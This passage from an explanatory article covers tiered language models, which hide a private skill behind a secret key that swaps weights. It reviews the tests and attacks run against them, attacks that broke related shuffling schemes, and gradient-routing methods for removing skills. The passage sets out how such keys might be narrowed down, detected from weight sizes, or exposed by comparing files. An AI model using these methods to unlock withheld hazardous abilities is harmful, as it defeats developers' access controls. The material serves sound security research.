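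The parts fit in their new places because all the layers of a transformer have the same design, with different learned weights. How much a move matters probably depends on which layers it connects. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) copied the weights of whole layers over those of other layers in GPT-2-Medium, an older model with 24 layers. Copying between the fifth and sixth layers changed the predictions very little (average KL divergence 0.036), while copying between the first two changed them much more (2.60). A TLM's key moves single heads and neurons, so these numbers do not apply directly, but they suggest that a key that mostly swaps parts between similar neighbouring layers would give a weaker lock than one that swaps parts between distant layers. El Feghali and colleagues drew their keys at random.

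### Why a finished model cannot simply take a key

It would be convenient if a developer could lock an existing model by picking a random key, applying it to the model and fine-tuning the rearranged version on private data. El Feghali and colleagues tested this by making random swaps in Qwen-3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. As in their own keys, a quarter of the swapped parameters were in attention heads and three quarters were in neurons.

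Swapping 5% of the parameters reduced accuracy on MMLU from 74.7% to 50.8%. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. The paper puts chance at around 10%, which would understate the damage. Each layer of a trained model depends on what the earlier layers have computed, so a few misplaced parameters disrupt every layer after them.

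Fine-tuning repaired only part of the damage. In a second experiment, the team used a key to rearrange an ordinary model with 180 million parameters, then fine-tuned it in that arrangement on 2 billion tokens of Spanish. Its loss on English text started above 5 and fell during training, but never fell as low as a TLM's in either configuration. The 180-million-parameter TLM finished pretraining with a loss of about 3.13 in its keyed configuration.

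These experiments rule out the low-compute way of locking an existing model, but continuing to pretrain a finished model in both arrangements at once might still work. That might take far less compute than starting again, which would matter a great deal to companies that already have large models. El Feghali and colleagues report no test of this approach, and their own method fixes the key before pretraining begins.

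### Pretraining both configurations together

Pretraining should make both configurations competent at ordinary text while making the public one depend as little as possible on the tier parameters, the roughly 5% of the weights that the key moves. The developer will later change those weights to add the private skill, which should have little effect on the public configuration.

A full training step runs the same kind of public text through the model twice, once in the public configuration and once with the swaps in place. Each pass gives a loss and a gradient. The program then treats the two groups of parameters differently. Let S stand for the tier parameters and R for the rest, and let L_pub and L_key be the losses on public text in the two configurations. The gradients used for the update are

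for S: ∇L_key

for R: λ₁ · ∇L_pub + λ₂ · ∇L_key.

El Feghali and colleagues set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.5, so the remaining parameters are updated using the average of the two gradients. The tier parameters are updated using only the gradient from the keyed configuration.

Suppose slightly increasing one parameter would raise the public loss at a rate of 0.4 and lower the keyed loss at a rate of 0.2. If the parameter belongs to R, the program averages 0.4 and −0.2 to get 0.1, and reduces the parameter a little. If it belongs to S, the program uses only −0.2 and increases the parameter, even though this raises the public loss.

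The public configuration still uses the tier parameters in its calculations, but training never adjusts them to suit it. It can improve only through changes to the other 95% of the weights, which learn to compensate for the tier parameters roughly as if they were background noise. The tier parameters may still contribute something useful in their public positions, though, because they are also learning English in their keyed positions. El Feghali and colleagues accept that later changes to the tier parameters will disturb the public model to some extent.

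At the end of this stage, neither configuration has a private skill, because all the training text so far has been public. The two perform about equally well. When given a recipe for tomato pasta sauce and the start of a sentence about deepening its flavour, the smaller TLM suggested lemon juice in its public configuration and tomato paste with olive oil in its keyed one.

TrojanNet trains the public and secret tasks together. A TLM has the advantage that its developer can pretrain first and choose the private data later, though the developer must still decide at the start whether to have a private tier and which key to use.

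### Adding the private skill

The second stage fine-tunes the keyed configuration on private data. The program freezes all the other parameters and changes only the tier parameters. Each step works as follows:

1. With the swaps in place, the model predicts a batch of private text, and the program computes the loss.
2. With the swaps undone, the model predicts a batch of public text. A saved copy from the end of pretraining predicts the same text, and the program measures the KL divergence between the two.
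3. The program adds the private loss to the KL divergence, multiplied by a chosen strength β, and adjusts the tier parameters to lower the total.

In symbols, the program lowers

L(S) = L_private(S) + β · E[ KL( P₀ ‖ P_S ) ].

Here L_private is the keyed configuration's loss on private text, P₀ denotes the saved public model's predictions, P_S denotes the public configuration's predictions with the current tier parameters, and E is an average over public text. El Feghali and colleagues also add a small penalty on large tier parameters to limit their growth.

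The value of β determines how much weight training gives to keeping the public model stable relative to learning the private skill. The main experiments use 0.1. At that setting, a change that increases the KL divergence by 0.05 adds 0.005 to the total loss, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the private loss by more than 0.005. With β at 1, the private loss would have to fall by more than 0.05. In tests of a range of values on the smaller TLM, the keyed configuration learned Spanish better when β was lower, but there was more drift from the model's earlier behaviour on public text.

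No term in this loss directly stops the public configuration from learning the private skill. The KL penalty compares predictions only on public English text, so it does not penalize the public model for improving at Spanish. The separation has to come from the arrangement of the weights. The tier parameters acquire new values that are useful in their keyed positions, where they process the output of particular layers. In the public configuration they sit in other layers, where those values are of little use. The earlier pretraining also helps, because it taught the public configuration to rely on other weights.

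A larger key gives the private skill more parameters to use, and in the team's tests it lowered the loss on private text. It also makes pretraining slightly less effective, because more of the network has to work in two positions. With a 5% key, the 650-million-parameter model finished pretraining with a slightly lower loss in both configurations than it did with a 10% key. A developer hiding a demanding skill, such as advanced work in virology, might need a larger key than a language or a set of biographies did, which would reduce the quality of the public model.

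This stage can also run without the KL penalty, which removes the need to keep a saved copy of the model in memory. Training then uses a weighted mix of three losses, with 70% of the weight on the keyed configuration's loss on private text and 15% on each configuration's loss on public text. On Spanish, the keyed configuration learned noticeably better this way, but the public model kept its original behaviour slightly less well. The mix was less reliable with more than one private tier, so the KL penalty remained the standard method.

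El Feghali and colleagues also fine-tuned an ordinary model on the same Spanish text, updating the same 5% of the weights without any swaps, and it reached a similar final loss. This shows that the rearrangement itself does little harm at this scale, but not how much better either model would have been if all its weights had been free to change.

### Counting the possible keys

Someone who wants to guess a key needs to find the right swaps among all the possible ones. Suppose that there are N slots of one kind, for instance all the neurons in the model, and that the key makes k swaps. Each slot can take part in only one swap, so the key involves 2k slots. The number of possible keys is

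M(N, k) = N! / ( (N − 2k)! · 2^k · k! ),

where N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1. The formula combines the number of ways to choose the 2k slots with the number of ways to pair them. The factor 2^k is there because swapping A with B is the same as swapping B with A, and k! because the order of the swaps in the list makes no difference.

With six slots and two swaps, a key involves four slots. There are 15 ways to choose four slots out of six. Four slots, say A, B, C and D, can form two pairs in three ways: AB with CD, AC with BD, or AD with BC. That gives 15 × 3 = 45 keys, and the formula agrees:

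6! / ( 2! · 2² · 2! ) = 720 / 16 = 45.

The formula counts too many keys because it includes swaps within a layer, which TLMs do not use. If the six slots are two layers of three neurons each, both swaps cross between layers in only 18 of the 45 keys. El Feghali and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper bound. The difference is small in a model with dozens of layers, since most randomly chosen pairs fall in different layers.

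The number of possible keys, M, also determines how much space a key takes up. A developer could number the keys and send a user only the number, which takes log₂ M bits. For 45 keys that is about 5.5 bits, so six bits are enough. For a TLM, the size of the key is the sum of the bits needed for the heads and the bits needed for the neurons.

### How large a key is

El Feghali and colleagues compare the key with the main alternative, a LoRA adapter that the developer gives only to authorised users. On Spanish, an adapter with 1% as many parameters as the smaller TLM performed about as well as a 5% key, so the comparison uses those two sizes throughout.

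| Parameters in the model | 1% LoRA adapter | 5% key | Adapter size divided by key size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 3 MiB | 5.85 KiB | 560 |
| 650 million | 11 MiB | 12.71 KiB | 859 |
| 1 billion | 16 MiB | 16.70 KiB | 995 |
| 100 billion | 1.9 GiB | 265.58 KiB | 7,378 |
| 200 billion | 3.7 GiB | 539.06 KiB | 7,140 |

The team trained TLMs of only the two smallest sizes. The remaining rows are calculations that assume a 1% adapter would still match a 5% key in a model hundreds of times larger, which nobody has tested. The key sizes are also for an ideal encoding that the team did not build. Their actual files are larger because they list every swap as text.

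The gap in size between an adapter and a key grows with the model because an adapter stores values, while a key stores the positions of neurons. In a larger model, each neuron has more incoming and outgoing weights, so the adapter has more values to store, but the number that identifies the neuron gets only slightly longer.

Small keys are convenient, but the saving matters less than the ratios suggest. Anyone who can download and run a model with 100 billion parameters has already handled a file of roughly 190 GiB, so another 1.9 GiB adds little. If size did matter, a developer could use TrojanNet's method to generate the whole list of swaps from a short secret number. This would shrink the key to a few dozen bytes for a model of any size, though a key that small is easier to leak.

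A key of 5.85 KiB contains almost 48,000 bits, while the keys that protect ordinary encrypted files typically have 128 or 256, so an attacker who tried keys one after another would never finish. But an attacker might find a way to narrow the search, and El Feghali and colleagues offer no cryptographic proof that this is impossible. Unlike an encrypted file, the released weights can carry traces of how the developer trained them.

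### What tiered training costs

Running the model in both configurations at every step roughly doubles the compute needed for pretraining, which would probably rule the method out for a large developer. Running the keyed pass only once every f steps reduces the extra computation to about 100/f percent, or 5% when f is 20.

The team pretrained several copies of the smaller TLM with different values of f to measure the effect on quality. The public configuration was equally good in all of them. The keyed configuration improved as its passes became more frequent, but the gains were small beyond one pass in 20. Later fine-tuning removed most of the remaining difference, and the final loss on Spanish was nearly the same for every value of f.

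The second overhead is that the smaller TLM needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model of the same design to reach the same loss on public text, because training never adjusts some of its parameters to improve the public configuration. If the 6% also applies with one keyed pass in 20, which seems likely because the public configuration did equally well at every frequency of keyed passes, the two overheads together come to about 11% more computation than ordinary pretraining.

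The experiments were small. On eight Nvidia H100 processors, pretraining took about 12 hours for the smaller model (18 billion tokens) and three and a half days for the larger (65 billion). Fine-tuning a single private tier took between half an hour and ten hours, and an experiment with three tiers took about 27.5 hours. An extra 11% is only a few hours of computing at this scale, but on a frontier model it could cost many millions of dollars, which the developer would have to spend before knowing how well the gating works. Leaving a module or an adapter out of the release can be cheaper. The strongest argument for the more expensive method is that the public gets every weight.

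Applying the key takes authorised users very little time. On one H100, making the swaps took about 1 millisecond for a model with 180 million parameters, 3 milliseconds for 1 billion and 41 milliseconds for 30 billion. These timings may be too low. The paper lists 878 neuron swaps for the smallest model in this test, but the counting formula implies about 2,200 for a key of 5.85 KiB. Even storing both positions for all 878 swaps would take less than 4 KiB. The timings and the key sizes therefore seem to describe different keys, and a full 5% key might take two or three times as long to apply, which is still a fraction of a second.

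The current software copies and rewrites the selected weights, which uses a lot of memory. El Feghali and colleagues suggest that a better version could leave the weights in place and look up each head or neuron through an index. One server could then handle public and authorised requests in the same batch from a single copy of the model. Nobody has built this yet, but it would be the most practical advantage of TLMs over separate models for an organisation that serves both kinds of user.

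### Several tiers in one model

For developers who may want more than one level of access, El Feghali and colleagues extend the design to several private tiers, each with its own key and separate set of tier parameters. A user at the second tier applies the first and second keys together and gets the skills of both tiers. A user at the third applies all three keys. The keys move different parts of the network, so the user can apply them in any order.

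Each pretraining step runs the public configuration and one keyed configuration, taking the private tiers in turn. On the second tier's turn, the keyed gradient alone updates the parameters that the first two keys move, while a mixture of the public and keyed gradients updates all other parameters, including the third tier's. This trains the public configuration to work without each set of tier parameters.

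Fine-tuning then adds the private skills one after another, starting from the lowest tier. Only the current tier's parameters change. For tier i, the program lowers

L = L_i + β_pub · Σ K_j + β_tier · Σ D_j.

L_i is the loss on the tier's own private data. K_j measures how far configuration j has drifted from its pretrained behaviour on public text, and the sum includes the public configuration and every keyed one. D_j measures how far a lower tier has drifted on its own private data since its fine-tuning ended, and that sum runs over the tiers below i. Without the last term, teaching the third skill could damage the first two. Because of this term, the developer must keep the private data of the lower tiers to add a higher one.

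El Feghali and colleagues tried this with three tiers in a 180-million-parameter model. Each key moved a different 5% of the weights. They fine-tuned the first tier on German, the second on Turkish and the third on Spanish, with 2 billion tokens of each. Every tier learned its language, and the lower tiers kept theirs while training continued on the higher ones. The public configuration's loss on English varied by less than 0.005 over all three stages, about a seventieth of the gap between the smaller and larger TLMs.

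Three languages are a fairly easy test, since learning Spanish is unlikely to make a model forget German grammar stored in a separate set of weights. Skills that overlap more, such as finding software flaws and exploiting them, might interfere with each other or be harder to keep on different levels.

The ladder suits organisations where higher clearance includes everything below it. It does not suit a developer who wants to give virologists one skill and security researchers another, because whichever group has the higher clearance gets both. In principle a user could apply the second key without the first, but the model is never trained for that combination, so it would probably work badly. Preparing the model for every combination of three keys would mean training eight configurations instead of four, and ten keys would require 1,024.

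## Whether the secret rearrangement keeps the skill private

El Feghali and colleagues checked whether a skill taught to the keyed configuration of their TLMs also appeared in the public one during normal use. They then tried to extract private knowledge without the full key, as a downloader might. No private knowledge appeared in the public configuration in either set of tests. However, the extraction attacks all targeted one collection of invented facts. Unlike most abilities that a developer would want to withhold, these facts cannot be learned from any other source.

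### Three skills that the public configuration did not pick up

For the language test, the team fine-tuned the keyed configuration of the 650-million-parameter TLM on 4 billion tokens of Spanish web text. Its loss on Spanish fell, while the public configuration's losses on Spanish and English hardly changed. The loss curves for Portuguese were nearly the same. Given the prompt "La capital de España es" ("The capital of Spain is"), the keyed configuration continued in grammatical Spanish with a phrase meaning "one of the cities of the province of Madrid". The public configuration completed "es" as "español" and then repeated the whole phrase.

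Loss is a sensible measure here, since predicting Spanish text is the skill itself. Small differences in loss can matter a lot. The two sizes of TLM finished pretraining with English losses of 3.13 and 2.79. That gap of 0.34 means the larger model typically gave the correct next token a probability about 40% higher than the smaller model did.

The team trained the keyed configuration of the larger TLM to follow instructions using Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers. They tested it with AlpacaEval, in which another language model reads two answers to the same instruction and picks the better one. The keyed configuration won more than 85% of its comparisons and the public configuration about 15%. These shares add up to roughly 100%, as they would if the judge had compared the two configurations with each other. If so, the result shows only how the keyed configuration compares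 with the public one, and the keyed configuration could still be poor at following instructions.

The samples suggest that the rearranged configuration was at least coherent. When asked to describe the winning play in a championship game, it wrote about a pass from Peyton Manning to Wes Welker. The public configuration repeated "The pass is a touchdown pass", roughly as expected of a small model just after pretraining.

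The third test used facts that existed nowhere else. The team invented 400 people, each with an age, profession, hobby and salary. Alice, for example, is a 42-year-old doctor who enjoys swimming and earns $83,472. Each person was described in four short sentences, arranged in all 24 possible orders, which made 9,600 texts. The keyed configuration of the smaller TLM trained on these for about 27 epochs, or passes through the data. The team then gave the model three of a person's sentences and asked for the missing detail, counting an answer as correct only if every token was right. The keyed configuration recalled every detail, while the public configuration recalled none.

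These results rule out the simplest failure, in which private training also teaches the skill to the public model. They do not show that a downloader cannot recover the skill, since a password-locked model also performs badly until someone fine-tunes it.

### Fine-tuning on half of the biographies

In the first attack, the downloader has half of the private data but not the key. If the public configuration could still use what the model learned from the other half, training on the first half might recover that knowledge, much as training on a few correct answers unlocked whole subjects in the password-locked models.

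The team fine-tuned all the weights of three models on 200 of the biographies: an ordinary model, a TLM without private training, and the TLM whose keyed configuration had memorised all 400. Each model learned the 200 biographies perfectly within a few epochs, but none recalled any of the other 200, even after 100 epochs.

The TLM with the hidden memories did no better than the two models that had never seen the biographies, so this kind of fine-tuning apparently did not unlock the memories. On the evidence so far, a TLM resists such unlocking much better than a password lock does.

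The test may still have missed a fainter leak. No two of the invented people share a profession, a hobby or a salary, so training on one half teaches the model answers that, apart from the ages, are all wrong for the other half. The model will tend to repeat those answers. Counting only complete answers also hides small effects. A more sensitive test would compare the probabilities that the three models give to the correct answers. If the TLM with hidden memories gave them even slightly higher probabilities than the others did, some private knowledge would be leaking.

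### Teaching a general skill again

Nobody can work out one invented salary from a list of others, so a model that has never seen the second half of the biographies will score about zero on it, however long it trains on the first half. The attack can detect unlocking, but it can't be used to measure how hard it would be to teach the withheld ability from scratch.

That matters for Spanish and instruction following, because a downloader can teach the public configuration either skill with material from elsewhere and would hardly need to look for the key. El Feghali and colleagues ran the fine-tuning attack only on the biographies, but their own training runs give a rough idea of the compute needed for the other two skills. Teaching Spanish took 20 processor-hours on H100s for the smaller model and 80 for the larger, and instruction following took 12. A downloader could do the same with the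 public weights, and could change all of them instead of only 5%. The Alpaca data and a vast amount of Spanish text are free to download.

No gating method can prevent this, so the weakness is not specific to TLMs. A fairer test is whether the public configuration learns the skill from less text than a model that never had it. The team could check this by repeating the biography experiment with Spanish, fine-tuning the same three kinds of model on increasing amounts of text and comparing their losses. If the TLM with hidden Spanish needed less text than the others to reach the same loss, the difference would show how much its published weights had helped.

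There is some reason to expect a difference. Private training leaves values useful for Spanish in the tier parameters, although the public configuration puts them in the wrong layers. All the layers read from and add to the same running list of numbers for each token, and Garcia found that neighbouring layers in GPT-2-Medium can be similar enough to stand in for each other. A neuron that responds to Spanish verb endings might therefore be of some use a layer or two from its proper place, and fine-tuning could build on that.

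Advanced virology, the kind of skill that worries developers more, falls somewhere between these tests. Some of it is measurements and laboratory details that nobody could guess, so the biography result is relevant. Much of the rest is in textbooks and published papers, which a downloader could use to teach the public model.

### Guessing part of the key

In the second attack, the downloader knows some of the correct swaps. The team applied random subsets of the swaps to the smaller TLM, from 5% of them to all of them in steps of five percentage points, with 100 subsets at each step. Recall of the biographies stayed near zero up to 90% and then rose steeply. Scoring individual tokens instead of complete answers made little difference. A 5% key for this model has about 2,200 neuron swaps, so leaving out roughly 220 of them was enough to keep recall near zero.

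El Feghali and colleagues write that the key behaves "more like a cryptographic secret than a soft access control". This result is reassuring if only part of a key leaks, but a partial leak seems unlikely, because every authorised user has the complete key and anyone who leaked it would probably leak all of it.

The experiment is more useful as a clue to how hard it would be to search for the key. If each correct swap improved recall a little, an attacker could find the swaps one by one. But recall evidently does not improve until nearly all the swaps are correct. An attacker who does not know the private facts also could not measure recall, and would need another signal.

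An attacker might use performance on ordinary English to judge how close a guessed arrangement is to the correct one. Pretraining made the keyed configuration good at English, so a nearly correct arrangement might handle English better than a wrong one. English might improve gradually as the correct swaps accumulate, or it might stay poor until the end, as recall did. El Feghali and colleagues do not report which happens, though this would matter more to an attacker than the recall curve does. They selected swaps at random, so their results are also little guide to how well an attacker could do by using failed guesses to choose later ones.

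The enormous number of possible keys is weaker protection than it looks. The smaller TLM's key contains almost 48,000 bits. Suppose an attacker already knew exactly which 4,400 neurons the key moves. The number of ways to pair them is

4,400! / ( 2^2,200 · 2,200! ),

which is about 23,500 bits, so half of the secret would remain. But many of those pairings produce the same model, because the order of neurons within a layer makes no difference. An attacker only has to find the right layer for each neuron. According to McGill-NLP, this model has 12 layers, which leaves 11 possible destinations per neuron and about 15,200 bits in all.

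That is still far too many combinations to try, but the problem is now 4,400 small questions with 11 possible answers each. An attacker who could check each answer separately would need at most about 48,000 trials, while one who got no feedback until nearly all the answers were right would never finish. The recall experiment supports the no-feedback case, but only for one signal.

El Feghali and colleagues did not test structured searches for the arrangement, analysis of the model's internal activity, or attacks that combine clues from the weights with knowledge of the task, and they list all three as limitations. They also offer no proof that finding the key is hard, and they warn that models much larger than 650 million parameters may leak in new ways.

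### Traces in the published weights

The third attack is an attempt to find the tier parameters by their size. The team added up the magnitudes of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and of each head's four groups of weights. They compared each neuron or head with the others in its layer, then picked the same number as the key moves, choosing the smallest, the largest, or those furthest from the average.

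The table gives the results as F1 scores, which combine the share of the attacker's picks that are correct with the share of keyed parts that the attacker finds. The two shares are equal here because the attacker picks as many parts as there are keyed parts, so a score of 0.54 means that 54% of the picks were correct.

| Parts ranked, and rule for picking them | Spanish | Biographies | Three tiers, three languages |
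|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, smallest first | 0.522 | 0.543 | 0.333 |
| Heads, smallest first | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| Both, smallest first | 0.520 | 0.542 | 0.333 |
| Both, furthest from average first | 0.325 | 0.336 | 0.413 |

In the models with one private tier, random picks would score only about 0.05, so the weights clearly contain some information about which parts the key moves. El Feghali and colleagues say the test favours the attacker, who knows the size of the key and which weights move together. A real downloader may know both. McGill-NLP's model card gives the key's size (5%) and the kinds of parts it moves. A developer could withhold those details, but security is fragile when it depends on hiding the design as well as the key.

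The trace may come from a training penalty that is easy to remove. In the Spanish and biography runs, the team penalised large tier parameters, which pushed those weights towards zero. The team left the penalty out of the three-tier run, where the trace among neurons was much weaker. El Feghali and colleagues link the improvement to training several tiers, but the missing penalty could explain some or all of it. They suggest training the tier parameters to match the other weights in size. Training a single-tier model without the penalty would be a simple first test.

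An attacker who knew exactly which parts the key moves would still have to work out where each one goes. The partial-key test suggests that a mostly correct key is not enough to unlock the skill.

However, a developer could expose the complete list by accident. Private fine-tuning changes only the tier parameters, so anyone who had the weights from before and after this stage could compare the two files and see which parameters had changed. The developer would therefore have to keep the earlier version private. Updating the private skill in an already public model would cause the same problem, because people would still have the old file.

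### How other secret arrangements failed

Several groups have secretly transformed or shuffled a network's numbers, usually to protect a company's weights or a user's prompts. None of their schemes hides a skill the way a TLM does, and the attacks that broke them do not carry over directly to TLMs. But their designers also had good results against the attacks they had tried, and sometimes relied on the number of possible shuffles for security.

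TaylorMLP is the closest in purpose, because it was meant for models that people download. In *Taylor Unswift*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024) replaced the weights of a model's feed-forward blocks with the coefficients of a Taylor series, a sum that approximates a function near a chosen point. Users could run the model, but only slowly, and the method was meant to prevent them from working out the original weights. In the team's tests, attempts to reconstruct the weights by training on data failed.

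Simple algebra succeeded. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, noticed that the same hidden weight appears in several of the published coefficients. If w is the weight, f the block's fixed function and s a second hidden number, the coefficients have the form

Θ_n = w · f⁽ⁿ⁾(s) / n!,

where f⁽ⁿ⁾ is the n-th derivative of f. Dividing one coefficient by another cancels w, which leaves an equation with only s unknown. Once s is known, w follows.

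Across six models with up to 13 billion parameters, Yang and colleagues recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the protected weights to within 1% of their true values. Recovering those of the largest model took less than ten minutes on a machine without a graphics processor and cost about $0.22. A TLM is released without extra equations of this kind, and the values of its weights are not secret. As with TaylorMLP, though, the evidence for its security comes from a few attacks that its designers thought of.

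Like a TLM, some services for running models privately rely on a secret rearrangement. They shuffle a user's hidden states before a server sees them, to keep the server from reading the prompt. In three such designs, PermLLM, STIP and Centaur, the huge number of possible shuffles was meant to protect the prompt. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) showed in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* that the server does not have to try them. It can guess the prompt one token at a time, run each guess through the model, and check whether the result matches one of the shuffled states. The server sorts the numbers in both before comparing them, so their original order doesn't matter.

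The attack works because the server can confirm each token separately. For a vocabulary of V tokens and a prompt of N tokens, this takes about V × N guesses instead of V^N. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, Thomas and colleagues perfectly recovered between 97.6% and 99.9% of prompts of up to 50 tokens, even when the designs shuffled both the order of the tokens and the numbers within each one. The server must also see the shuffled states. Someone who downloads a TLM has nothing equivalent, because they never see the keyed configuration running. If a developer offered that configuration as a hosted service, attackers would see some of its outputs, which might help them check guesses.

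A more recent attack shows that a shuffle with many possible orders can produce few distinguishable results. *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies KV-Cloak, which protects the intermediate results that a server stores while a model reads a prompt by hiding each block of them with secret transformations and a fresh shuffle. A block of 16 tokens has 16! possible orders, about 21 trillion. But if an attacker submits a prompt that repeats one token, all the rows of data in the block are identical, so shuffling them changes nothing. Only the position of a single marker row still varies, which leaves just 16 distinguishable results.

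Comparing those results exposed the secret transformations, which KV-Cloak reused for other people's prompts. On 3,000 real user prompts, Yi and colleagues recovered every token in the stored blocks, though not their order, and KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the flaw. The number of possible shuffles is therefore only an upper limit on security. The same is true of the number of keys for a TLM, because keys that send the same neurons to the same layers are equivalent. This particular attack would not work on a TLM, because someone who downloads it cannot feed chosen inputs to the keyed configuration. But Yi and colleagues also found that regularly changing KV-Cloak's secrets stopped attackers from applying what they had learned to later prompts, and a developer cannot change the key of a TLM that people have already downloaded.

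ArrowCloak's technique is the closest to the TLM's because it shuffles the weights themselves. It protects a company's fine-tuned model on a customer's device. A secure chip holds the secret, while an ordinary graphics processor, which the customer can inspect, does most of the calculation with disguised weights. Earlier schemes of this type rescaled and reordered the columns of weights. They failed because fine-tuning barely changes a column's direction, so an attacker could match each disguised column to one in the public model the company started from. ArrowCloak therefore also adds a different multiple of one secret column to each column, which changes the columns' directions.

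Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that they could detect this shared addition as a pattern and remove it, after which matching worked again. In six tests on models for classification, image segmentation and image generation, they recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the hidden order without querying the protected model. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94% to more than 99% of test inputs.

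The attack needs the public model as a reference. A TLM trained from scratch has no public counterpart, so a downloader could not match its neurons to known originals. They might instead try to infer where each neuron belongs, since training shaped the tier parameters to work with the layers around their keyed positions. It is unknown whether the weights retain enough evidence of this to identify the right layer, but this seems to me the most worrying of the untried attacks.

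ArrowCloak's designers had linked its security to Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem that underlies some modern encryption and that experts believe is hard. A valid argument would show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve that problem. Liu and colleagues found that the designers had only rewritten their scheme to look like the problem, which proves nothing about how hard the scheme is to break. The TrojanNet paper's proof about hidden shuffles does not establish that TLMs are secure either, because it concerns only the hardest cases.

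Yang and colleagues want designers of weight-release schemes to borrow the methods of cryptography. The designer would define a game between a developer and an attacker, state what the attacker knows and what counts as winning, and prove that no efficient attacker wins more than a negligible share of the time. For a TLM, the attacker might win by making the published weights perform the private skill with fewer resources than it takes to teach the skill to an ordinary model. Nobody has proved such a result for TLMs, and doing so would be difficult because it depends on what training can achieve. Yang and colleagues also want people to attack such schemes thoroughly before anyone uses them, which is more practical for now.

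### Work since June 2026

No outside team appears to have published an attack on TLMs or a replication of them. A related method, in Choi's 2026 MIT course report *Secret Coordinates*, uses secret rearrangements that leave a model's behaviour unchanged but are meant to make the weights harder to edit without a key. The report includes a proof for one kind of edit in a very simple two-layer network. Its stated aim is not to keep what the model does confidential, so even if the method worked on large models, it would not hide a skill.

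The TLM group has made outside testing easier. McGill-NLP now offers TLMs in eight sizes, from about 20 million to 650 million parameters. The key to the 70-million-parameter model is public, and the group also trained an ordinary comparison model with the same design and amount of text. The listed training data is public web text, so testers would have to add a private skill themselves. They could then measure how quickly the public configuration learns Spanish, whether English performance can guide a search for the key, and whether either weakness grows with model size. These experiments would take little compute at this scale, but few people may be trying them, since the 70-million-parameter model's page showed only 218 downloads in a month.

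## Training a skill into a module that can be withheld

A developer who doesn't want to depend on a secret arrangement can use excision, which means deleting the part of a model that holds an ability before publishing the rest. But ordinary training does not keep a skill in one part. Training on any text can adjust any parameter, so knowledge of virology ends up spread through the network and mixed with grammar, chemistry and general biology.

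Researchers have tried to find and remove such knowledge after training, but models pruned this way can relearn the concept very quickly. The alternative is to decide before training which part of the model will hold a skill.

### Gradient routing

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) made a text's subject determine which parameters the text can change during training. The model processes every text with the whole network and predicts the next token as usual. The training program then multiplies the gradient at chosen points by a mask, where 1 lets the gradient through and 0 blocks it.

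To remove a skill, they used a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Add extra neurons to some layers of an untrained model.
2. Train the model on everything. On selected words in sensitive texts, lower or even reverse the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, so that the added neurons do most of the learning.
3. Delete the added neurons, then fine-tune briefly on harmless text to repair the damage.

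The first language test used a model with 28 million parameters and a collection of children's stories. Stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland counted as sensitive and made up a fifth of the collection. When every sensitive story had a label, data filtering (leaving those stories out of training) removed the ability most durably. When some labels were missing, gradient routing did better than filtering, even after fine-tuning on 64 sensitive stories. But gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and this effect grew as the team routed more text.

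A virology test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters shows how rough the early method was. The team routed only 20 words and word pieces, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text, but by even more, 1.94, on ordinary web text. The team then repaired the model with web text and retrained it on two biology documents. Compared with the model before deletion, the loss was 0.18 higher on biology and 0.03 higher on web text. The model had lost some knowledge specific to biology, but an increase of 0.18 means the correct next token was typically only about 17% less likely.

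### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a cleaner version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. It reserves a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the sensitive subject. The treatment of each text depends on its label:

| Text | Forward pass (prediction) | Backward pass (correction) | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|---|
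| Labelled sensitive | Whole network | Gradients for all unreserved parameters set to zero | Reserved only |
| Labelled harmless | Reserved parameters set to zero | Normal | Unreserved only |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | Normal | Both |

Training on harmless text with the reserved parameters at zero prepares the rest of the network to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero, which removes whatever they had learned.

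Cloud and colleagues use masks that block the gradient partway through the network. This changes the gradients that reach earlier layers and still lets sensitive text update some weights outside the reserved part. SGTM computes all the gradients normally and then discards the unwanted ones.

Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the skill to remove. They hid the labels on some of the Spanish text and measured how much Spanish ability remained after removal. When a fifth of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After removal, its Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leak of less than 1%. A filter that missed the same text would leave all 144 million tokens in the training data. The leak shrank as the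 models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, although all are tiny by current standards.

Their second test was to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. The article labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, so some were wrong, and many articles on medicine or chemistry also contain biology. For comparison, the team trained one model without the biology articles and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry, or earth and environment. SGTM left the model worse at biology than either filter did, but better at the neighbouring subjects than the stricter filter did. It needed about 5–6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

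The team then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it matched an unfiltered model on biology. This took 13 million biology tokens after RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles hidden states. It took 85 million with the weaker filter and 92 million with either SGTM or the stricter filter. The unfiltered model had read about 137 million biology tokens, so recovery from SGTM took two-thirds as much, which looks far more like learning the subject than regaining access to knowledge the model still had.

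SGTM's small lead over the weaker filter may be partly because the SGTM model is slightly worse overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, the two regained the targeted ability at about the same rate in the later stages of fine-tuning.

### GRAM's core and modules

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues, a team led by the company AE Studio with collaborators at Anthropic, published a version for several skills at once. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) give each feed-forward block a large core and one small module per sensitive domain. For an input x, the block computes

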